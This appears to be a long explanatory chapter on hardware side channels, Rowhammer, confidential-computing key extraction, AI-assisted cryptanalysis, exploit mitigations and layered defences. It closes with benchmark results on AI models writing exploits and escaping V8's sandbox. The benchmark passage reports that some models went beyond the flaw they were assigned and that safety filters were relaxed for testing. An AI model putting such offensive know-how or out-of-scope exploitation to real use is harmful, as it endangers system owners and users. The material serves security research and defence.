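A processor could carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes data to arrive from main memory, so modern processors keep working instead of waiting. Suppose a program holds a list of ten items and a visitor asks for item 5,000. The program compares that number with the length of the list and should refuse the request. If the length hasn't arrived from memory yet, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier comparisons and continues as if the prediction were right, which is called speculative execution. If the length arrives and the prediction proves wrong, the processor discards the results of the instructions it ran early.

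Some traces remain, though. Suppose the memory where item 5,000 would be holds one byte of a password, and its value is 83. If the program's next instruction uses that value to look up entry 83 in a second table, the processor copies the entry into its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The copy stays there after the processor discards everything else. An attacker who measures how long each entry takes to load will find that entry 83 loads fastest, which reveals the byte.

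Researchers disclosed this flaw, called Spectre, in 2018 together with Meltdown, which doesn't depend on a wrong prediction. On processors with the Meltdown flaw, an ordinary program could request data belonging to the operating system's kernel, and the processor would briefly work with that data before blocking the read.

The program in the Spectre example checks the length of its list correctly, so it has no bug to fix. Programmers can add instructions that stop speculation at dangerous points, but they have to find all of those points, and comparisons followed by look-ups are extremely common in software. Chip makers can change some of a processor's behaviour by updating its microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip. Turning speculation off entirely would stop these leaks, but it would make modern processors much slower.

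### An old flaw in rented machines

L1 Terminal Fault, another flaw from 2018, lets a virtual machine on certain Intel chips read anything in the innermost cache of its processor core, even data that belong to somebody else. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues explain in *Rain* that cloud companies can stop the leak completely only by using newer chips or a setting that slows their machines unacceptably. The companies instead empty the cache before a virtual machine starts running on a core, and they don't let two customers use the same core at once.

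The hypervisor, the host's software for running virtual machines, still uses the core. Hertogh and colleagues found hypervisor code that contains half of the Spectre pattern. It can look up data past the end of a list, but it lacks the second look-up that would reveal the result. This is harmless alone, but it lets an attacker choose which data the hypervisor loads into the cache, and L1 Terminal Fault then reveals them. Google tried to remove all such code from the hypervisor in 2020 but missed one instance.

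With permission from Google and Amazon, the researchers rented machines as ordinary customers and attacked only their own virtual machines. At Google they stole a web server's private key, which would let a thief impersonate the website, in 25 of 28 attempts. The successful attempts took 14.2 hours on average, mostly spent locating things in memory, and heavy traffic from other virtual machines made no significant difference. The attack leaked about one byte per second, and about half the bytes were wrong on the first reading, partly because of a defence that Google has not made public.

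At Amazon the same method revealed only harmless data about the host, because Amazon keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's reach. Google has since added a similar defence, and Linux developers have fixed the hypervisor code that made the attack possible, but the flaw in the chips remains. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors, and 4 of Google's 20, might still run on affected chips.

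Newer chips have had similar flaws. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that lets a virtual machine read memory belonging to QEMU, the host program that helps run it. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the attack read 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors, and related weaknesses affect all AMD generations from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's older Coffee Lake processors. SecurityWeek reports that finding and copying a disk-encryption key took about 18 minutes.

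VMScape was easier to work around. The host can clear the processor's stored predictions before QEMU runs, which typically slows the system by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing protections, applied through Linux, are enough on its processors. A workaround can therefore stop a particular attack with little slowdown, but it leaves the underlying flaw in place for later attacks to exploit.

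### Flipping bits without writing to them

Main memory stores bits as electric charges arranged in rows. The charges leak away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading one row also drains a little charge from the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row often enough between refreshes to change a bit in a neighbouring row. The usual rules about which program may write where don't prevent this, because the attacker's program never writes to the bit that changes.

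A random bit flip may do nothing or crash a program. A flip in a page table, which records the physical memory each program may use, is more useful to an attacker. It can give a program access to memory that belongs to the operating system, and the program may then be able to give itself full rights.

Memory makers responded by tracking which rows a program reads most often and refreshing their neighbours early. These trackers usually hold 4 to 28 entries, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026), so an attacker can fill them by reading many decoy rows. Operating systems can leave empty rows around sensitive data, but *SLasH-DSA* (2025) reports that this uses a lot of memory and slows the system considerably, and that some attacks reach past the empty rows.

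Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, usually enough to repair one flipped bit in a small block or to detect two. Three flips can look like a different single error, which the memory then repairs incorrectly. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack called Phoenix defeated the error correction in DDR5, the current standard for main memory. The standard now also includes a counter for every row of memory (*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, 2026). These counters could stop the attack properly, but they are part of the memory chip, so owners of older memory would have to replace it.

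### From a graphics card to the whole computer

Graphics processors, which also run most AI models, have their own memory. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card for workstations and cloud servers, with error correction switched off. In the six sections of memory they tested, they could flip 34 bits, nine of which were suitable for the attack. Finding the suitable bits took about three hours of testing per bit. With one such bit, an ordinary program on the card could take control of all the card's memory in less than twenty seconds.

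They then took over the rest of the computer through a software flaw. NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the operating system's kernel, accepted a length from the card without checking it and wrote past the end of its buffer, much as Fenwick's login service does with a long name. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used data from the card without checking it. NVIDIA can add the missing checks in a normal update, which would block this route to the rest of the computer but leave the card's own memory exposed.

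NVIDIA recommended error correction to protect the card itself. It reduces speed by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default. A few months later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that error correction wasn't enough. Earlier attacks had flipped between 16 and 758 bits per gigabyte on the A6000. By working out how the cards combine memory requests and when they refresh threatened rows, the team flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four models with error correction off.

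With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped the card until somebody reset it. Lin and colleagues could also take control despite error correction, because it missed some triple flips and because the card kept running for about ten milliseconds after a double flip, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data.

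### Chips that vouch for themselves

Some processors encrypt a customer's data in memory so that even the cloud company cannot read it, a technique called confidential computing. The chip also signs a statement about what it is running, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote customer can check the signature before sending any secrets.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained such a key with a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. They built it from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The device captures only encrypted data, but the chip always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way. They recorded how known values look when encrypted, which let them recognise those values later and work out the key.

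Intel's earlier chips for personal computers encrypted the same data differently each time they wrote it to memory. Intel dropped this feature from its server chips so that the chips could encrypt a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them microcode cannot change the encryption engine, so existing chips will stay exposed for as long as they are in use. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its products' protections, and AMD, whose chips are also affected, takes the same position.

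An attacker can get the necessary physical access by buying a server, then extract its key at home and sign false statements for any computer. Customers who trust the signature would send their secrets to a machine that doesn't protect them. The method doesn't get the attacker into a server in somebody else's guarded data centre, and services that rely on these chips have started checking where the hardware is. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone could extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips, so even a guarded building may not protect all of these chips.

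### How much an attacker could reach

None of these attacks would get a stranger into a server in Fenwick's own office. Spectre and Rowhammer usually need the attacker's code to be running on the machine already, so the attacker would first have to exploit a software flaw or steal a password. They are mainly useful for crossing the barriers inside a computer, including the sandboxes in which Buterin would confine unverified code.

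Shared cloud machines and web browsers run strangers' code by design. *Thunderhammer* (2025) notes that researchers have carried out Rowhammer attacks from virtual machines and browsers. An attacker can therefore rent a virtual machine or put code on a web page instead of breaking in, though a cloud customer normally cannot choose which other customers share the same physical machine.

These flaws leak data slowly, but the secrets an attacker needs can be short. The web server's key in the attack on Google's cloud was 256 bytes long, which takes a little over four minutes to read at one byte per second. A gigabyte would take about 32 years at that rate, or about a year at VMScape's 32 bytes per second. An attacker would therefore use such a leak to copy passwords or keys, then log in with them and download the files at normal speed.

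An attacker can also run many slow attacks at once, so a large campaign need not take long or be expensive. If an attacker could rent a small virtual machine on each of a million vulnerable hosts for ten cents an hour, the rent at 14.2 hours per attack would be about $1.4 million. Getting the cloud company to place the machines that way without noticing would be harder. Each attack would also yield only one stolen key, which is much less than control of the host.

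Rowhammer is harder to use on a large scale than a flaw in widely used software, because the bits that flip vary from one memory chip to the next and an attacker has to test each card separately. The best pattern of reads also depends on the type of memory and its defences. An AI system could automate this testing, but it couldn't make the memory respond any faster.

Criminals have rarely been caught exploiting these hardware flaws, and Hertogh and colleagues knew of no realistic attack on a commercial cloud before theirs. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring noticed their experiments over several months. The more likely reason for so few known attacks is that criminals have easier ways in. An attacker who had run out of those would have more reason to exploit hardware flaws.

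### AI and closed designs

Researchers have started giving language models parts of this work. *uGen* (2026) uses AI agents to write demonstration attacks on processors, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses them to work out from the outside how a processor behaves. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses language models to help look for leaks through traces such as timing, and says that nobody had studied this use systematically. In all three, people chose the kind of problem and built the system around the model. It is unclear whether any AI system has found a new kind of hardware flaw unaided.

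Finding these flaws is harder to automate than finding bugs in software. A sanitizer catches a memory error at once, but the evidence that a processor leaks a secret is a small, noisy difference in timing on a chip whose design is not public. AI could still make known flaws much more dangerous, because language models are already good at the sort of work that researchers have done by hand. Hertogh and colleagues had to compare fragments of leaked memory to work out how Google's and Amazon's hypervisors arrange their data, and Lin and colleagues read NVIDIA's driver code to find the missing checks.

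Secret designs slow attackers down. Both teams put much of their effort into working out undocumented behaviour, but the secrecy didn't stop either of them. It also hinders outside defenders. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how reviewers of Intel's confidential-computing software found code that looked as if it would leak the host's memory, but the exploit they wrote didn't work. They could not be sure why until Intel confirmed that its processors stop speculating at that point.

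I think secrecy about a chip's design hurts outside defenders more than attackers. An attacker can experiment on the chip until one attack works, but a reviewer wants to know that no attack will work, and failed experiments can't establish that without the design. Chipmakers have the design, so they could search it for flaws with AI before manufacturing, when a flaw still costs little to correct.

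## What cryptography puts out of reach

Encryption is probably the network defence that a cleverer attacker would find hardest to defeat by reasoning. Nobody knows how to calculate a web server's private key from its encrypted traffic with a realistic amount of computing, so the researchers who stole one from Google's cloud copied it from the machine's memory instead.

### Guessing a key

When someone opens a file on Fenwick's server from home, both computers encrypt the traffic with a cipher, a method of scrambling data under a secret key. The usual one is AES, a US government standard since 2001. Its shortest key has 128 bits, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An eavesdropper who makes 10^18 guesses a second would need

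3.4 × 10^38 / 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds

to try them all. That is about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A millionfold speed-up would still leave about 10^7 years, and the defender could cancel it with a key 20 bits longer, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

Cleverness doesn't speed up guessing an AES key, because a wrong guess gives no hint of the right key. Someone opening a cheap combination lock can feel when the first number is right and move on to the second. But if a guess at a 128-bit AES key is wrong in just one bit, the decrypted text looks as random as it would with any other wrong key.

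An attacker would instead look for a shortcut, some pattern that survives the scrambling. AES with a 128-bit key works in ten rounds. Each round swaps every byte for another from a fixed lookup table, mixes the bytes and combines them with material from the key. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how fast the patterns disappear. The table shows the best attacks that people had published before AI systems were used in this work. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the first three, and the last comes from *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger).

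| Rounds | Steps needed | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 | Far less than a millionth of a second |
| 6 | 2^40 | About a millionth of a second |
| 7 | 2^99 | 20,000 years |
| 10 (full AES) | 2^126.1 | 3 × 10^12 years |

The attack on the full cipher dates from 2011 and is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Designers can make the scrambling in such a cipher as messy as they like. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green doubts that many more hours of intelligent effort will untangle it.

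Green is less confident about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a key and lets anyone check a digital signature. It needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other unless you know a secret. Such a problem needs structure, which an attacker may also be able to exploit. People have found only a handful of suitable problems. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of recovering two prime numbers from their product. Green thinks too few people have studied even the older problems for anyone to be certain that no good attack remains.

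### Proof and experience

Nobody has proved that breaking AES or RSA is hard. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that one cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable, but it needs a random key as long as all the messages it protects combined, so hardly anyone uses it.

For other schemes, cryptographers can often prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem. The problem may still turn out to be easy, and the proof may contain a mistake. The designers of KINDI, a public-key scheme that never became a standard, had published a proof that it resisted a certain attack. Fluri and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 found an error in the proof and used it to recover the secret key.

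Confidence in AES rests on 25 years of failed attacks by cryptographers. Newer schemes have a shorter record. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys that was designed to withstand quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. SIKE's users had to exchange some extra information about their secrets, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to exploit it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the break took an hour on a laptop. It depended on a mathematical idea that even a million times more computing power would not have given an attacker.

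### What AI has added

Only a small group of specialists used to search for such ideas. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found attacks on several ciphers and on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The table includes these and the other main AI-assisted results.

| Scheme | What the attack reached | Distance from a practical break |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128, the standard cipher | 7 of 10 rounds, from 2^99 steps to about 2^90 | Three more rounds, and even this attack is impractical |
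| LEA, a cipher for low-power devices | 13 of 24 rounds, in under an hour on a desktop computer | 11 more rounds |
| Serpent-128, an older cipher | 6 of 32 rounds, in practice | 26 more rounds |
| HAWK-512, a proposed signature scheme | From 2^150 steps to at most 2^108 | Still impractical, but below its 128-bit target |
| McEliece, a public-key scheme from the 1970s | Keys from a prize challenge, some within minutes on a laptop | Works only for particular parameters, with no break of the standardised version |
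| SpoC-128, a cipher that NIST did not adopt | The whole key, from two queries | None |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, post-quantum standards | A better quantum attack on much larger versions | At the sizes in use, far costlier than older attacks |

The AES attack was an advance but is nowhere near usable. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, reports that Mythos found a way to avoid guessing one of nine bytes of the key. At 10^18 steps a second, this cuts the computing time from 20,000 years to between 24 and 104 years. But the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take 1.3 million years at the same speed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that, on a measure that also counts those messages, the improvement is only about 2.7 bits, or a factor of six or seven.

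A day after the announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which describes a faster seven-round attack based on a related property. They say that it does not threaten full AES either. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) suggests that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack may matter more than the attack it found. That failure is further evidence that AES is hard to break, but one model's search adds only a little to 25 years of failed attempts.

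Each of the two main results, on AES and HAWK, cost Anthropic about $100,000 in computing. Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right, because the attack is too large for anyone to test by running it.

The attack on HAWK, which had reached the third round of a NIST competition for signature schemes, did more damage. Two researchers had proved in 2025 that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would weaken such a scheme, but nobody knew of one in HAWK. Mythos found one and worked out the attack in about 60 hours, under an operator who was not an expert in the field. The 2^108 steps for HAWK-512 are an upper limit, and a more speculative estimate is 2^81. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^108 steps would take ten million years and 2^81 would take a month. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers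 withdrew it the next day.

Saarinen also used AI to refute an attack on HAWK. In June 2026, four researchers had claimed a much faster break that depended on some unproven assumptions. Saarinen implemented most of the attack in two days with two language models and found that one assumption failed. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, wrote after Anthropic's announcement that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis".

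Green points out that the HAWK attack required no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. If thoroughness is AI's main advantage so far, the schemes in most danger are those that few experts have examined. One example is SpoC, which skipped a scrambling step when the message was empty. Two Claude models independently noticed that this exposed the key. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* expects the same trouble for the private ciphers that manufacturers build into industrial equipment and small devices, many of which cannot receive a replacement cipher. That is a forecast, but attackers can now look for such flaws with much less effort than before.

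In late November, rumours spread that AI had broken the RSA encryption that protects online banking. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* recounts that Elon Musk repeated the claim. The attack Anthropic actually published, on 30 November, was a quantum attack on module lattices rather than RSA. Module lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on them. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

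In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), independent cryptographers explain that, because of how the attack scales, enlarging these schemes would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. They expect better versions of the attack soon but don't know whether any will threaten the sizes in use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told NPR that cryptography is in a period of "enormous volatility". The distance to a practical attack is less reassuring because attacks don't always improve gradually, and SIKE was broken in one step.

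The move to post-quantum algorithms continues because a large quantum computer would break RSA much more easily than ML-KEM, and eavesdroppers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must change how their most important systems agree on keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign data by the end of 2031, with the remaining systems to follow by 2035. The review group advises organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly.

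### When the mathematics holds but the protection fails

Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, also had five AI models attack 142 schemes, nearly all of which had no published practical attack. The models broke 14 at full strength. Two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had flawed designs, and another two had specifications that left out something important. The models broke the other ten by exploiting mistakes in the code that implemented them.

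Cryptography in daily use fails in this way too. When a program connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, in which an organisation it trusts states that a particular key belongs to the bank. The organisation signs a hash of the certificate's contents. wolfSSL, a library that performs this check on billions of devices, did not check that the hash was long enough or of the right type, so it could accept a signature that was not tied to those contents. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found the flaw and built an exploit that could forge certificates for a fake bank website, so that the site would look genuine to visitors. An attacker would not have needed the trusted organisation's key or any advance in mathematics.

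wolfSSL's developers have repaired the flaw, along with 20 other security issues, as heise online's *Security vulnerability* reports. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5194* adds that it affected only programs that used the common type of signature alongside certain newer ones, including ML-DSA. A manufacturer that switched on ML-DSA to prepare for quantum computers may have exposed its devices by doing so. Formally verified routines would have prevented this only if the proof had covered the certificate check as well as the arithmetic.

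An attacker can also steal the key, for instance through a hardware flaw. The 10^13 years apply only to someone who has to guess the key, and only if it is well chosen. If Fenwick derived a key from a password of eight lower-case letters, there would be only about 2 × 10^11 possibilities, and the attacker with 10^18 guesses a second would try them all in less than a microsecond.

Data also has to be decrypted before people and programs can use it. An intruder who controls an employee's laptop can read a file as soon as the employee opens it, however strong the encryption that protected it in transit.

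Sound cryptography mainly stops an attacker from taking over many machines by tampering with the traffic between them. Someone who controls a router can block Fenwick's traffic but cannot read the files passing through. They also cannot slip malicious code into a signed update, because each server checks Fenwick's signature before installing anything. The attacker has to break into one end instead, perhaps by exploiting each server separately or by finding a flaw like wolfSSL's in the code that checks the signature.

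Fenwick's signing system would be a better target. An attacker who copied the signing key could get all thirty thousand servers to accept malicious code, provided they could also deliver it. Fenwick could keep the key in a separate device that signs updates without revealing the key. That would prevent theft of the key, but an intruder who controlled the computer that sends updates to the device could still have it sign a malicious update.

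## From a flaw to control of a system: exploits and layered defences

An attacker who cannot read Fenwick's traffic or forge its updates has to break into a machine at one end, and finding a flaw there is only the first step. Most flaws do not give an attacker control. Some can only crash a program, while others reveal a few bytes of memory that hold nothing secret, or let an attacker overwrite memory that the program never uses again.

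*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path from flaw to control into five stages. The attacker first gets the program to run the faulty code, then triggers the fault, often causing a crash. The third stage produces "primitives", small abilities that work every time, such as reading any memory address the attacker picks. These may work only within one region of memory, so the fourth stage extends them to the rest. In the fifth, the attacker makes the program run instructions of their choice.

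### Protections inside a program

In the 1990s, Fenwick's missing length check would have made most of this easy. An attacker could send an overlong name that contained instructions and overwrote the record of which instruction comes next, so that the program jumped to the attacker's instructions and ran them. Processors no longer run anything in memory meant for data. Attackers responded by stringing together short pieces of code that the program already contained.

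Compilers can also put a secret number, called a canary, between the 64 characters and the record. A name long enough to reach the record changes the canary first, and the program checks the canary before it uses the record. This defence fails if another flaw reveals the number, or if the attacker can write to the record without changing the canary.

Control-flow protection checks where a program jumps. With a shadow stack, the processor keeps a second copy of each return address, the record of where a function should return, in memory that ordinary writes cannot reach. It stops the program if the two copies differ. Control-flow integrity restricts other jumps to a list of permitted destinations. An attacker can still use permitted destinations in a harmful order, or leave the jumps alone and change data. If the memory after a visitor's name stores whether the visitor is an administrator,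 an overlong name can change that value from no to yes without affecting any jump.

Memory tagging can stop the bad write itself. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block one of 16 tags. The address a program uses to reach a block also carries a tag, and the processor checks that the two match. Fenwick's 64 characters would fill four blocks with the same tag. The 65th would land in a block with a different tag, and the program would stop. Tagging also catches most uses of memory that the program has already freed, because that memory has a new tag by then.

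Memory tagging does not stop attacks that use logic flaws, or writes that stay within correctly tagged memory. Attackers may also be able to learn the tags. In 2024 researchers read them on a Google phone through speculative execution, the processor behaviour that Spectre exploits. Apple's version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It checks every tag immediately instead of reporting a mismatch later, keeps different kinds of data apart, and includes measures against leaks through speculative execution.

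An attacker who does not know a tag has about a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it. If Fenwick's service restarts after every crash and nobody reads its logs, fifty guesses give a 96% chance that at least one is right. If somebody takes the server offline after the first crash, the attacker's chance stays at about 6%.

### Barriers around it

A sandbox limits what a program can do once an attacker controls it. Chrome, for example, runs a website's code in a process that cannot open the user's files. V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, also has its own sandbox. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that this sandbox replaces raw memory addresses with positions in a limited table, so a corrupted object cannot point anywhere in memory. Sandboxes fail because the programs inside them still rely on outside code for tasks such as drawing on the screen. That code can have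 flaws, and so can the operating system's kernel underneath.

Privilege separation applies the same idea to accounts, which is why Fenwick's login service has few rights. Fenwick could also split the service so that the part reading strangers' messages can open files only through a smaller, more trusted part. An intruder would then need a second flaw, either in the trusted part or in the kernel. Administrators can also limit which kernel functions ordinary programs can call, leaving less kernel code for an intruder to attack.

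Network segmentation restricts which machines can connect to each other. A hospital can let its Fenwick server connect to the file store but not to the payroll system or the scanners. Exceptions tend to accumulate, though, and the systems that install updates or make backups need to reach nearly everything. Monitoring records what happens on the network and raises an alert when something looks wrong, but it doesn't block anything by itself, so it works only if somebody responds in time.

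Two layers of defence failed at the American retailer Target in 2013. Thieves used a heating contractor's password to enter a system for suppliers, moved from there to the shops' tills, and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's monitoring software had raised alerts, but staff did not act on them.

A big advantage of the outer barriers is that they can work against flaws nobody knows about. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs because none of them depends on a particular patch arriving in time.

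### What five layers are worth

Suppose an attacker faces five layers and gets past each one half the time. If the layers are independent, a single attempt gets past all five with a probability of

0.5^5 = 0.031,

or about 3%. That sounds safe, but if failed attempts cost the attacker nothing, a hundred of them succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%.

Now suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the intrusion, because somebody notices and shuts the attacker out for good. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failure is fatal. The attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, and the chance that success comes first is

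p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 0.031 and d at 0.1, that is about 24%. The table repeats the calculation for other defences.

| Defences | One attempt | 100 free attempts | Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent layers | 3% | 96% | 24% |
| Six independent layers | 1.6% | 79% | 14% |
| Ten independent layers | 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| Five layers that always fail together | 50% | Nearly 100% | 91% |

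The extra layers help, but an attacker who can retry without penalty can offset each one by making twice as many attempts. Against ten layers, 3,200 attempts again give a 96% chance of success. AI makes attempts easy, so layers without detection mostly delay attackers.

In the last row, the layers share a weak point. If five sandboxes all rely on one kernel, a single kernel flaw may defeat all of them, and two independent layers would be better. Detection and independence therefore matter more than the number of layers.

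The 96% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. If one layer has no hole the attacker can find, every attempt will fail.

Attackers also don't have to start over after each failure. Someone writing an exploit on their own computer can get past one layer, save the result and work on the next. If each try at a layer has an even chance of success, getting past five layers this way takes ten tries on average, compared with 32 if all five must fall in the same attempt. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes roughly this claim, arguing that to an AI agent, a stack of sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors is "an iterated version of the same problem". It also reports the opposite view from the author's old friend at a large vendor, who expects layered defences to keep exploits difficult even once flaws are easy to find. Both can be right, because getting past the layers one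 at a time can still be hard, even though it is far easier than getting past them all at once.

An intruder in a live network can also usually keep the access already gained, but can't practise in private. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) treats this lack of private practice as the main difference between writing exploits and carrying out intrusions. An AI agent can search for an exploit offline for as long as someone pays for the computing, and a quick test shows whether it works. In a live network, one wrong action can get the agent thrown out and ruin the operation.

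If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the intrusion, an intruder who keeps the access already gained gets past one layer 91% of the time and past all five 62% of the time, well above 24%. If defenders catch half of all failures, the chance of getting past all five falls to 13%.

### How well AI systems write exploits

Three sets of tests from 2026 measured the offline part of this work.

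| | Task | Protections | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan | A zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, in six scenarios | Several switched on, up to a shadow stack and a sandbox | GPT-5.2 in all six, Claude Opus 4.5 in four |
| Wang and colleagues | 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, in two hours | Off, then on for the flaws that a model had exploited | Mythos Preview 157, then 45; GPT-5.5 120, then 21 |
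| Lee and Brumley | 41 known flaws in V8, each with its patch, in up to three tries of 300 turns | All that V8 normally has, including its own sandbox | Mythos Preview 18, GPT-5.5 none |

In his hardest scenario, Heelan asked GPT-5.2 to write a file to disk from an interpreter with all its file-handling functions removed. He switched on non-executable memory, control-flow integrity, a shadow stack, randomised addresses and a sandbox that prevented the usual trick of starting a command line. The agent succeeded in just over three hours by chaining seven calls to existing functions. That run cost about $50, or $150 including the three others he ran alongside it.

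His agents' exploits all used known gaps in the protections, as human-written exploits normally do, and none broke a protection in a new way. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so he could not be sure the result would carry over to them.

Wang and colleagues tested models on more realistic targets: 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. A model succeeded if it read a secret that only unauthorised code could reach. With the protections off, Mythos exploited 17% of the flaws. Turning them on stopped 71% of its exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. This is a good result for defences that are mostly decades old, but 45 of Mythos's exploits still worked.

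Some of the remaining flaws may also be exploitable. When Wang and colleagues combined every model's results, including some six-hour runs, the number of exploited flaws rose from 157 to 239 of the 898 (27%). Some of the other 659 surely allow nothing worse than a crash, but nobody knows how many are exploitable, because most have no known exploit to compare with.

Mythos also reached the secret another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 another 90, by using a different flaw from the one assigned. In a few cases the model had rejected its assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the official scores understate what these models could do to the same programs. But OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed their safety filters for the tests, and with OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 exploited nothing.

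Lee and Brumley recorded how far each of their nine models got. For four of them, the table shows the number of V8 flaws on which the model reached each stage, in the best of three tries.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the fault | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained primitives inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
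| Gained primitives outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could run the faulty code because the patch showed where it was. But in May the sandbox stopped the publicly available models almost completely, though GPT-5.5 used one flaw to run its own code when working through OpenAI's command-line tool. Mythos escaped the sandbox with 21 of the 35 flaws that had given it primitives inside it. Mythos cost an average of $204 per try, against $51 for GPT-5.5.

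Success here still falls short of control of a computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these benchmarks, compares it to taking over one browser tab. The attacker would still have to escape from the process that confines the tab. The paper adds that the stages at which models stall match those in Anthropic's earlier tests on Firefox, where weaker models could trigger flaws but not build on them.

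They also describe an exploit that Mythos wrote for a flaw whose public exploits depended on luck. Mythos's version worked nearly every time, using a plan that Lee had once discussed with the writer of an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complicated. This reliability matters a great deal for the calculations above, because an exploit that works on the first try leaves defenders no failed attempts to notice.

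These results change the argument over whether Mythos was overhyped. Older models with good workflows could find many of the same flaws, but in spring 2026 they were much worse at exploiting hardened software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* suggests that people missed the difference partly because models already scored near the maximum on older tests. Mythos's lead was unlikely to last long. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within six to twelve months.

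Writing a simple exploit no longer requires such a model. Forescout, a security company, tested eight models from 2026 on two training exercises. Four, including two open models that anyone can download, wrote a working exploit for the easier exercise. Three others only caused a crash, and the last refused. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.5 solved the harder exercise. In the company's tests a year earlier, 93% of models had failed at writing exploits.

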